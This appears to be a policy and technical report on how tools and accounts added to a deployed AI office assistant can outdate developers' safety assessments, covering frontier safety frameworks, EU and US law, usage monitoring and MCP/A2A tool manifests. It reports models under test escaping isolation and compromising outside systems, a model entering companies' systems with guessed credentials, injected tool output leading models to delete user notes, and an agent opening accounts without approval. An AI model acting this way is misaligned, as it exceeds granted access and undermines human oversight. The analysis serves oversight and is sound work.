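The provider of the office assistant can test its own catalogue of tools, but it did not train the underlying language model. For dangers that come from the model itself, such as skill at cyberattacks or a tendency to evade oversight, the provider relies on tests that the model developer ran before release. Those tests covered particular versions of the model with particular tools. A tool that a customer adds later could undermine the developer's conclusions, and the developer might never learn that it was added.

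### What developers test before release

Developers examine what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, whether their safeguards would prevent this, and how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. They focus on very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by misaligned AI, which has goals its developer did not intend. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar dangers, as well as nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. The harm from an assistant that unfairly rejects a few hundred job applicants falls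 far below these thresholds.

OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. It tests with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. As part of its biological weapons testing, it checks whether the model can work directly with tools, for example to order ingredients online. Google similarly tests with the scaffolding and computing power it expects people to use in systems built on the model.

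Some thresholds are already defined for models with tools. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels, if a version with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached this level "with the right tools and access".

A customer's tool is often less powerful than those the developer tested the model with. For example, a calendar adds little risk if the developer tested the model with a command line and a web browser. The assessment is less likely to still apply if the new tool offers something the tests lacked, such as control of laboratory equipment or an administrator's account on a bank's network.

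### Allowing for tools that come later

Developers know that people will find better ways to use a model after its release. The companies do not express their reasoning as a formula, but it amounts to this condition:

c + g < k

Here *c* is the ability the tests measured, *g* is the gain better tools, scaffolds and prompts might bring before the next assessment, and *k* is the level at which the model becomes dangerous. Developers can measure *c* more fully, leave a margin for *g*, or test again before *g* grows too large.

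A full measurement of *c* depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. OpenAI regards the capability shown in any single round as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Google allows for *g* by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. Reaching an alert threshold should signal that a model may become dangerous before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may adjust these thresholds or test more often.

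Anthropic has found this hard in practice. Its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) admits that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk of seriously underestimating the models' abilities low. The first version of the policy also required a sixfold safety buffer, but the tests in one area had not been designed to establish one. Anthropic also had no way to predict a buffer with confidence, and it dropped the figure from the next version.

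The company also changed how often it tests. It originally ran a full assessment at least every three months, but found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. In 2024, it switched to running a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Longer intervals allow more thorough tests but leave more time for tools and accounts to be added between them. All four of the assistant's changes happened within 40 days, so they could easily fall between two assessments.

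A safety margin also covers changes in an agent's ability better than changes in its authority. Giving an agent an account that can move a company's money does not make its model more skilful, so *c* and *g* may stay the same while the possible damage grows.

### What makes a developer assess a model again

Under the version of its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose a significantly greater risk of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed.

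OpenAI's framework has no fixed interval for reviews. OpenAI reviews each new frontier model (one of the most advanced) that it plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do. It also reviews significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as new features or the release of the weights (the numbers that training produces), if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

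Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks whether there has been a "substantial modification", a phrase that has a different meaning in the AI Act. A version qualifies only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google normally compares versions after further training, so a customer connecting a tool would not prompt a comparison.

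| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Would a customer's new tool fire it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the model is the same |
| Elapsed time | Every 3–6 months | No fixed interval | No fixed interval for each model | No, but a scheduled review might consider it |
| A new form of deployment | Mainly riskier internal use | Significant new features, fine-tuning or release of weights | Mainly high-risk internal use | Not normally, because the developer has deployed nothing new |
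| New evidence | Considered in the next Risk Report | Better elicitation, or signs that safeguards are failing | Incidents and monitoring after release | Only if the tool's effects come to the developer's attention |

OpenAI's new-feature trigger for reviewing its earlier reports depends on who supplies the tool. If OpenAI gave all its users a tool that could open accounts, it might have to review those reports. If thousands of customers connected such a tool themselves, the effect could be similar, but OpenAI would not have changed any deployment.

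A customer's tool can also remove a safeguard. One argument OpenAI allows is that a misaligned model is safe because its restricted permissions prevent it from taking harmful actions. This may be true of the system the developer tested but not of an agent with a new account. A provider that relies on this argument should check it whenever the agent's permissions grow, even if none of the developer's own triggers has fired.

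Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends partly on access. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for independent action and deception. Customers could therefore bring an unchanged model closer to the threshold by relying on it more or giving it more access. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments and other high-stakes settings. An office assistant is unlikely to be used in a setting like these.

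### Updates under the EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to treating a customer's new tool as a reason to reassess risk. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A developer that signs it gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

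The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The chapter's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities through access to more tools, material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier tests were misleading. For its most capable models, the developer must provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

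The chapter treats access to tools and weak human oversight as sources of risk. Developers must test the model with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use, considering the integrations they plan and those they know of for similar models. After release, they must gather information that could show whether the report needs an update. The European Commission adds that tool use or autonomy can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk.

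OpenAI has written these duties into a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its public summary for the EU Code and the framework that California requires. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise a model's report if new integrations increase the model's risk. This trigger is broader than the one for new features in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

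Even so, one company's CV-ranking service would not meet the Code's trigger, because it does not materially affect a systemic risk. A widespread change might meet it. For example, if office agents commonly began to open accounts and store keys without approval, the developer would have good reason to reconsider its assumptions about human oversight. However, it would first have to learn of the change, and developers often see little of the tools their customers connect.

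### Why adding tools does not create a new model

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties to assess it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use computing power as an indicative test. The company becomes a provider if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

where *C* is the computing power used for training. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

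Connecting a tool involves no training, so the left side is zero however powerful the tool is. The same is true of saved scripts, written skills, memories and new accounts. Running the assistant uses computing power but does not train the model. Therefore, none of the assistant's four changes could make the customer a provider of the model, although they may still affect who counts as the provider of the agent.

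Using training compute to decide when somebody other than the original developer must assess the model is a sensible way to divide the work. A company that connects a scheduling service cannot repeat tests on biological weapons, and making it try would help nobody. But training compute is a poor measure of how much a change alters risk. Giving an agent access to a hospital's systems can add serious risk and requires no training compute, while a long training run on legal documents may leave the most serious risks unchanged. A provider should therefore not treat the criterion as evidence that the original assessment still holds.

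### Modified models in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later training and other material modifications by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need another report.

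A customer's tool does not modify the model, so adding one would not normally require a new report. The law also lets large developers define what counts as a substantial modification. A developer could include major changes in tool access, but it has little reason to do so for tools it did not supply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian approach. It too places its duties on large model developers, so a customer does not take on a duty to report on a model by connecting a tool to it. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The authorities could therefore learn of a dangerous combination of model and tools from an incident report, after the harm or near-harm has occurred.

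### What supports the developer's conclusion

A provider that relies on a developer's conclusion should know what supports it. Anthropic accepts that when sabotage by misaligned AI first becomes plausible, a developer's safety argument may be fairly simple and rest mainly on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument would probably also need restrictions on the models, monitoring inside the company, and evidence that the models do not tend to deceive or sabotage users.

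Adding a tool can weaken some of this evidence more than the rest. An argument based on the model's limited ability can quickly become outdated, because the tool may help the model do something it could not do alone. The developer's internal restrictions and monitoring do not automatically apply when a customer uses the model. The model's tendencies remain, but it might behave differently with access that the developer's tests did not include. A provider that plans to give an agent extensive access should therefore find out which kind of evidence the developer mainly relies on.

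An outside reviewer can judge such an argument better than someone who reads only the public report. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive the Risk Report with few or no redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, its reasoning is sound, and the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions would stop readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request a review. For many models, a provider will have no comparable review and will have to rely on the developer's published account.

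### Incidents before release

Several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether release is the right moment to assess a model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that models under test had reached real outside systems. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes a test in which a Google model entered three companies' systems using guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes another case, in which models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

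An assessment completed just before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company moved safeguards into earlier stages. For models above a certain capability level, it now monitors all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run of this type.

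OpenAI adopted tool use as a trigger for monitoring its own models, but its published framework has no equivalent trigger for tools that customers connect. The company says it will revise the framework, so providers should check whether the next version adds one.

The incidents also started a dispute about whether the AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to stay in a closed environment but led to an accidental break-in is hard to classify. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits a planned trial much better.

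The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market", and that experts disagree about how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission explains what developers must do more convincingly than how it can enforce those duties. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but withdrawal achieves little before a model is on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

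### Checking the assessment behind the assistant

The assistant's provider cannot repeat the developer's tests, but it can compare the published results with the agent in use. For example, the developer may have tested the model with a web browser and a command line, and the assistant may still run the same version of the model.

| What to compare | What the provider should look for | The assistant on day 40 |
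|---|---|---|
| Model version | Has the developer updated or replaced the model? | No change |
| Tools in the tests | Were they at least as powerful as the agent's tools? | Probably, because a browser and command line allow more than ranking and scheduling services |
| Harms covered | Did the developer examine the harm that the new tool could cause? | Not unfair recruitment |
| Safeguards | Does the argument for safety assume limits that no longer apply? | Possibly, because the assistant can open accounts and store keys |
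| Later evidence | Has the developer published a newer report or disclosed a relevant incident? | The provider has to check |

The developer's assessment probably still applies after changes 1, 2 and 3, since they do not bring the model much closer to any of its thresholds.

Change 4 needs a closer look because the developer's conclusion may have assumed that a person approves every new account, which is no longer true of this assistant. A single scheduling account does not amount to a loss of human control, but the same harness may be able to open accounts without approval for every customer. The provider should ask the developer whether it tested the model with the ability to open accounts, and block that function until the developer answers.

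## Finding out which tools and accounts are connected

The assistant's provider must know the assistant has opened an account before it can ask the model developer about opening accounts. A tool call can involve four organisations: the model developer, the provider, the deployer and the tool's host, which runs the service behind the tool. Each sees a different part of the call, and none automatically has a full list of the agent's tools and accounts.

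### Following one call

On day 40, the assistant books a job interview through the outside scheduling service. Suppose its harness runs on the provider's servers and reaches the model through the developer's API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each loaded tool, including the inputs it accepts. The model replies with the name of the scheduling tool and the arguments for this call, which are the applicant's name, email address and interview time. The harness attaches the stored key and sends the request to the service. The service books the slot, emails the applicant and returns a confirmation, which the harness passes to the model.

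| Part of the call | Model developer | Provider | Deployer | Tool's host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | Yes | Yes | Only if the product shows it | Usually wrote it |
| Arguments | Yes | Yes | Only if the product shows them | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Only if the product shows it | Yes |
| Account used | Usually not, because the harness adds the key | Yes | Yes, if its own staff opened it | Yes |
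| Real effect | No | Only what the result reports | Within its own systems | Within its own service |

The model developer receives most of the text of a call but learns little about what happens as a result. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot tell whether financial trades ordered by its model take place.

The host knows what the account did in its own service, but not what the user asked for or what the agent did beforehand. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, adds that a web service's provider may not know it is serving a high-risk system, because the agent connects to the service only while running.

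The host may not know that an agent is calling. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. Only seven publish a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses they use, which would let a website recognise them. Six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, so that a website can verify where it came from.

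Nothing in the call tells any of the four organisations whether a better applicant missed out on the interview.

### How calls drop out of view

If the company installs the harness on its own machines, the provider sees only what the harness reports back. The model developer still receives the tool descriptions, arguments and results as long as it hosts the model, but receives nothing if the company runs a downloaded model itself.

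A saved script can hide even more. When the assistant writes the script that picks interviewees, the code is in the model's output, where the developer could read it. On later runs, the harness may return only a list of names, so the services the script called never appear in the model's input.

Vague descriptions also make tools hard to recognise. A tool called "process" that accepts any text gives little indication of its purpose, unlike one called "rank_candidates". If the assistant opens an account through a web browser, the record may consist of clicks and keystrokes, and someone has to work out from the surrounding text that the assistant registered an account.

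When an agent uses models from several developers, each developer receives only part of the record. Staufer and colleagues found nine products that explicitly let users choose among different companies' models. If one developer's model ranked the CVs and another's wrote the invitations, neither developer would have a record of both steps. Even a single developer that received every request may be unable to reconstruct the sequence. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent session.

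Finally, records may be deleted before someone needs to check them. Article 19 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but Schnurr points out that providers typically cannot access the logs of services they reach through an API. The Act sets no such minimum for agents outside the high-risk class. If the assistant's provider deletes its logs after 30 days and an applicant complains on day 90, the provider can no longer check what the ranking service returned on day 25.

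### What Anthropic measured in its own traffic

Despite these gaps, a model developer can learn a good deal. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use. Its model Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, using the system prompt and the conversation as context. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

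About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Actions that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still nearly 8,000 calls.

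These figures are estimates. Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests. Almost half of all calls came from software engineering, so the averages are a poor guide to agents in recruitment.

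The study is even less suited to detecting a new tool, because it measured calls rather than changes in an agent's set of tools. Anthropic also excluded groups of calls that came from too few customers, so one company's unusual tool would not appear in the results.

Judging each call separately can also make a dangerous chain of calls look harmless. In the study, the group of automatic meeting reminders had an average risk score of just 1.7. The assistant's interview invitations would look much the same, even though a script had selected the recipients.

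Anthropic has a fuller view of Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can link the requests in each session. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, so they had not stopped supervising it. But an assessor who assumed that a person approves every step would be wrong about many sessions. A later Anthropic study, also limited to Claude Code, covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

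### What providers disclose

Outsiders have much less information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 products, using public sources and correspondence with the companies. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries. Business agents, the category closest to the office assistant, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty. Only four products had safety documents about the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

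Many of the 30 products also give users little information about what their agents do. Ten provide a detailed record of the agent's actions, but twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. A company that bought one of those twelve would struggle to find out which tools its agent called last week. Yet 20 of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, so customers can often connect outside tools easily.

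The researchers did not test the products, and an empty entry may mean only that the company has not published the information. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some will have changed since. It is good evidence of how little a buyer could check from outside, but weaker evidence of how safe the products were.

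According to Staufer and colleagues, when a business customer configures an agent itself, neither the customer nor the provider has a full view of that agent. The provider cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Legal duties to pass on information

Four provisions of the AI Act require organisations to share information about high-risk systems.

| Provision | Who has to do what | Main limit |
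|---|---|---|
| Article 25(2) | The original provider helps whoever becomes the new provider of a modified system | No duty if the original provider clearly ruled out changing it into a high-risk system |
| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of tools, models and services agree in writing to give the provider what it needs to comply | Exempts free, open-source tools, but not general-purpose models |
| Article 26 | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents to the provider, and keeps logs for at least six months | Covers only logs under the deployer's control |
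| Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life | Depends partly on what deployers and others supply |

The Digital Omnibus made some of these duties more specific. According to DLA Piper, the help an original provider must give a new one now includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that a template for Article 72 monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before providers of recruitment systems will need it.

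Most of this information goes to the organisation that changed the system. CERRE finds no clear duty on that organisation to tell the original provider about the change. It is also unclear whether the original provider has to look for changes, which may be impossible if thousands of customers use its system through an API.

Article 26 does not fill this gap for the office assistant, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the assistant is not yet clearly one when HR connects the applicant-tracking system. A company that became a new provider would have to register the system in the EU database, where the original provider might find it, but it would not do so if it hadn't noticed the change. The company might still ask the original provider for documents, but it has less reason to do so here, because the provider excluded high-risk uses and so may owe it no help.

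The duty on tool suppliers is also hard to apply to agents. An agent may call a service minutes after finding it, and Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible in such cases. The exemption for open-source tools seldom helps, since free web services are not usually open-source. The duty also may not cover tools that an agent finds for itself, because Recital 88 of the EU AI Act refers to tools and services "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

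Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. This would sensibly spare a search engine from signing an agreement with every company whose agent uses it. But it could also exempt the assistant's CV-ranking service, which has far more influence on applicants. The provider of a high-risk agent could solve this by blocking any tool that influences decisions about people until the tool's host has signed an agreement.

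### Usage analysis by model developers

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office told model developers that analysing how people use a model can form part of their post-release monitoring under the EU Code of Practice. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives a similar account. The AI Office reasoned that evidence from real use complements pre-release tests.

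This supports studies like Anthropic's, but it does not require developers to record which tools each customer connects or to look for harms as small as those from one company's recruitment script.

### The case for and against more monitoring

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight of agents will require new infrastructure for monitoring them after release. One paper it found helpful, by Chan and colleagues (2024), covers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could show the scheduling service that an agent is opening the account and which company the agent works for. An activity log could show the company what the assistant did on day 25. A duty to report new tools would cover a different gap, because the provider would learn of HR's connection even if the harness ran on the company's machines.

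The main objection to logging tool calls in full is that they contain other people's data. When the assistant sends a CV to be ranked, the call's arguments include the CV, so a complete log would give the provider another copy of each applicant's history. Tool suppliers also want to protect their trade secrets. Schnurr warns that broad requests for information could be costly for suppliers with many customers, and that some may stop serving high-risk systems if the duties seem excessive.

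Monitoring could also concentrate data in a few companies. Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three developers could monitor most of these products. This would be efficient, but it would give the developers a detailed view of their customers' businesses, including those of some competitors. CERRE (2025) suggests that cloud platforms hosting many models could be central to monitoring risk, which raises the same concern.

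Schnurr proposes that suppliers share information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, share confidential details with the provider under contract, and give the most sensitive material to an authority or a trusted third party. The Act does not yet provide a separate legal basis for that last option. He also distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted, such as news of an update, from information that the provider requests, for instance after an incident.

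The same distinction can resolve much of the conflict over agents. To learn that an agent has changed, a provider needs to know the new tool's name, host and permissions, which account it uses, when it was added and who approved it, but doesn't need to read any CVs. The harness could send these details automatically, perhaps as an updated tool manifest, while the full logs stay with the deployer unless an incident gives the provider reason to request part of them. The assistant would have generated four such notices in 40 days, compared with perhaps thousands of logged calls.

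Even short notices can reveal business secrets. A new connection to redundancy-planning software, for example, suggests that the company may cut jobs, so the contract should limit what the provider may do with the information. Notices that cover only tools would omit an account that the agent opens in a browser it already had, so the harness should also report new keys and logins.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that such rules would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It sells models and agents, so it has an interest in avoiding these rules, but its figures on experienced users give the argument some support. Reporting new connections would be a much lighter requirement, because an agent normally gains tools far less often than it uses them.

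### Who would notice the assistant's changes

The next table shows when each organisation could first notice a change, assuming that the assistant still runs on the provider's servers and that nobody has set up alerts.

| Change | Company | Provider | Model developer | Tool's host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant-tracking system, day 10 | HR at once, other departments perhaps at the next review of accounts | Day 10, in the harness's settings | At the first call, in the tool's description | Day 10, as a new login that may look like a person's |
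| 2. CV-ranking service, day 25 | When a recruiter first sees a ranking, if that happens | Day 25, in the harness's records | Day 25, from the description and the CVs | Day 25, when CVs arrive, but without knowing that the assistant's provider excludes recruitment |
| 3. Script that picks interviewees, day 32 | When someone opens the assistant's files | Day 32, if it records saved files | Day 32, as code, and later only as output | No outside host |
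| 4. Outside scheduling service, day 40 | When someone sees a confirmation email, a bill or a query from an applicant | Day 40, when the harness stores the key | Day 40, from the steps of the registration | Day 40, as a new customer that may look like a person |

The provider is in the best position to notice the changes, because all four could appear in its own records on the day they happen. But recording a change does not alert anyone, so unless the provider looks for new tools, it may first hear of the ranking service from a complaint.

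The model developer also receives evidence of every change. It may receive the key to the scheduling account, because the assistant probably had to read the key before storing it. But this evidence arrives among millions of requests from other customers, and the developer has no list of the assistant's original tools to compare it with.

If the harness runs on the company's machines instead, the provider may know nothing until HR asks for technical support. The company would then have the most complete record, but HR may be the only department that knows about the first change, and perhaps nobody there knows about the other three.

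A simple alert would help in both cases. Whenever the harness gains a tool, saves a program or stores a key, it could notify the provider and a named person at the company who knows which uses the terms exclude. The first alert would reach them on day 10, which is 15 days before the assistant could rank anyone.

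## Recording and comparing tools with manifests and agent cards

The provider would learn from an alert on day 10 that the assistant had gained a tool, but to judge the change, it also needs a record of the tools it originally assessed. A tool manifest is a machine-readable list of an agent's tools that records what each one does and may access. Two standards supply part of this content. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a format for describing a single tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for agents that pass work to each other, has one for describing a whole agent. Both formats are designed to help software connect, so they leave out much of what a risk assessor needs.

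### What a tool definition contains

When a harness connects to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, it requests the server's list of tools. Under the MCP specification, each entry contains the tool's name and a schema describing the inputs it accepts. A plain-language description is optional, although the model relies on it to decide when to call the tool. The server can also add up to four yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour.

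| Hint | What it answers | Assumed if missing | CV-ranking service | Scheduling service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything outside it unchanged? | No | Yes | No |
| Destructive | Can its changes delete or overwrite something? | Yes | Not applicable | Only if it can cancel or move bookings |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Yes | No, it might book twice |
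| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Depends on how it works | Yes |

The defaults for these hints are deliberately cautious (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the hints describe effects on computer systems, which can be quite different from effects on people. The owner of the CV-ranking service could honestly label it read-only because it alters no records, even though it is the addition that most clearly makes the assistant high-risk.

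Many servers provide no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and that every server in the sample labelled either all its tools or none of them. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that only 26.0% of 98,291 tools lacked hints, but this share rises to 47.2% when they exclude one publisher that supplied 45.0% of the tools and labelled them all. Even a completed hint may mean little. Servers set the destructive hint on 65.8% of the tools, but it has no meaning for a read-only tool, which leaves 12.9% with a usable answer.

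The hints also rarely affect whether a person has to approve a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source products for running or building agents. By default, 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call, and in 39 the destructive hint made no difference. Some tools require the caller to set a "confirm" option, but a model can do this itself. In tests where a tool's output contained a planted instruction to delete one of the user's notes, models set the option and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions, although the instruction had not mentioned the option. An assessor therefore has to check the approval settings in the installed product.

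### How an agent learns that a list has changed

According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send a harness notices about tool changes only if the harness has opened a channel to the server and requested them. After a notice arrives, the harness fetches the tool list again to find out what changed. Servers that support these notices "should" send them but do not have to. They also keep no record of a subscription after a connection ends, so a harness that reconnects needs to fetch the whole list in case something changed in between. In the same July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) began to require servers to state how long a harness may treat a list as fresh. Until that time runs out, the harness may be working from an old copy.

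None of the assistant's four changes would have triggered these notices. A server sends one only when its own tool list changes, but the assistant gained its tools by connecting to new services and writing a script. A notice could help later if, for example, the owner of the ranking service added a tool that rejects applicants.

A server may also return different tools to different accounts, depending on their permissions. An assessor who requests the list with a test account might see fewer tools than the assistant does.

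### What an agent card contains

An agent card is a machine-readable description of an agent's identity, skills and ways to connect, which the agent publishes. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, a version number, the addresses where other software can reach the agent, the file formats it handles, and a list of skills, each with a name, description and tags. The provider's name, login methods and signatures are optional, and an agent can offer a fuller card to callers who log in.

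Several of the labels could mislead an assessor. "Capabilities" are communication features, such as whether the agent can send its answer in pieces as it works. "Security schemes" describe how other software logs in to the agent, but not which accounts the agent holds elsewhere. "Skills" are the services the agent offers to others. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes them as "largely a descriptive concept". In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) points out that the standard gives them no defined meaning beyond names, tags and examples. A skill called "office scheduling" could involve any number of tools, so the assistant could publish the same card on day 1 and day 40. If the assistant takes no work from other agents, it may not have a card.

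Assessors should compare the full text of agent cards rather than rely on the version number, because the provider decides when to raise it. The specification lets a web server label a card for caching by either its version number or its content. If the server uses the version number, other software could keep using an old copy after the provider has rewritten the skills without raising the number.

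### What a signature on a card proves

To sign a card, the provider first puts its contents into a standard order and layout, then computes a signature with a private key. A reader repeats the first step and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the card has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it.

Ghumare warns that signing protects a card's integrity but does not establish who signed it. An impostor could copy a trusted agent's card, replace the address and sign the result with their own key. Because a signature can include a link to the public key, a careless reader might fetch the impostor's key and find that the signature matches. Readers therefore need their own list of keys they trust.

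A valid signature also doesn't make the card true, complete or current. The format has no field for an expiry date, so a card signed at release would still pass the check on day 40, unless the key had expired or the provider had revoked it. MCP tool definitions lack even this protection. In March, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, criticised the lack of an integrity check, and the list of changes in the protocol's July revision does not include one.

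Signatures still help preserve a baseline. If the provider signs and dates the manifest it assessed, nobody can rewrite it after a complaint without being detected.

### What the assessor has to add

Four things that matter for risk are missing from both formats or only partly covered.

| What the assessor needs | MCP tool definition | A2A agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Account scope | No field for the account or its permissions | Only how others log in to the agent |
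| Data class | No field | File formats, but not whether a file contains personal data |
| Approval rules | No field, and the harness decides | No field, although an agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation |
| Reversibility | The destructive hint, but nothing on how to undo an action | No field |

Reversibility matters most when several tools act together. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with €1,500 for a trip that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the trip. It can cancel the hotel but loses the money for the flight. Neither tool's hints would have shown in advance which booking the agent could undo.

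Both formats allow extra fields, so a provider doesn't have to wait for the standards to change. Ordinary software will ignore fields it doesn't recognise, but this hardly matters if the provider only wants to compare versions of its own agent. A shared format would help buyers compare products. In March, five proposals for new MCP hints or closely related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on sensitive data.

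### AgentRiskBOM, a fuller record

Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM format (June 2026) extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that suppliers can give their customers. Its fields fall into ten groups, most of which would have been relevant to the assistant.

| Field group | What it records | What it could show about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business | The stated purpose is still office work |
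| Model | Developer, version, where it runs | No change |
| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of the instructions, who may change them | No change |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk level | All four additions |
| Memory and data | Types of data, how long the agent keeps them | Applicants' data, and any remembered corrections |
| Orchestration | Access to code, browsers and networks, limits on steps | It could run scripts from the first day |
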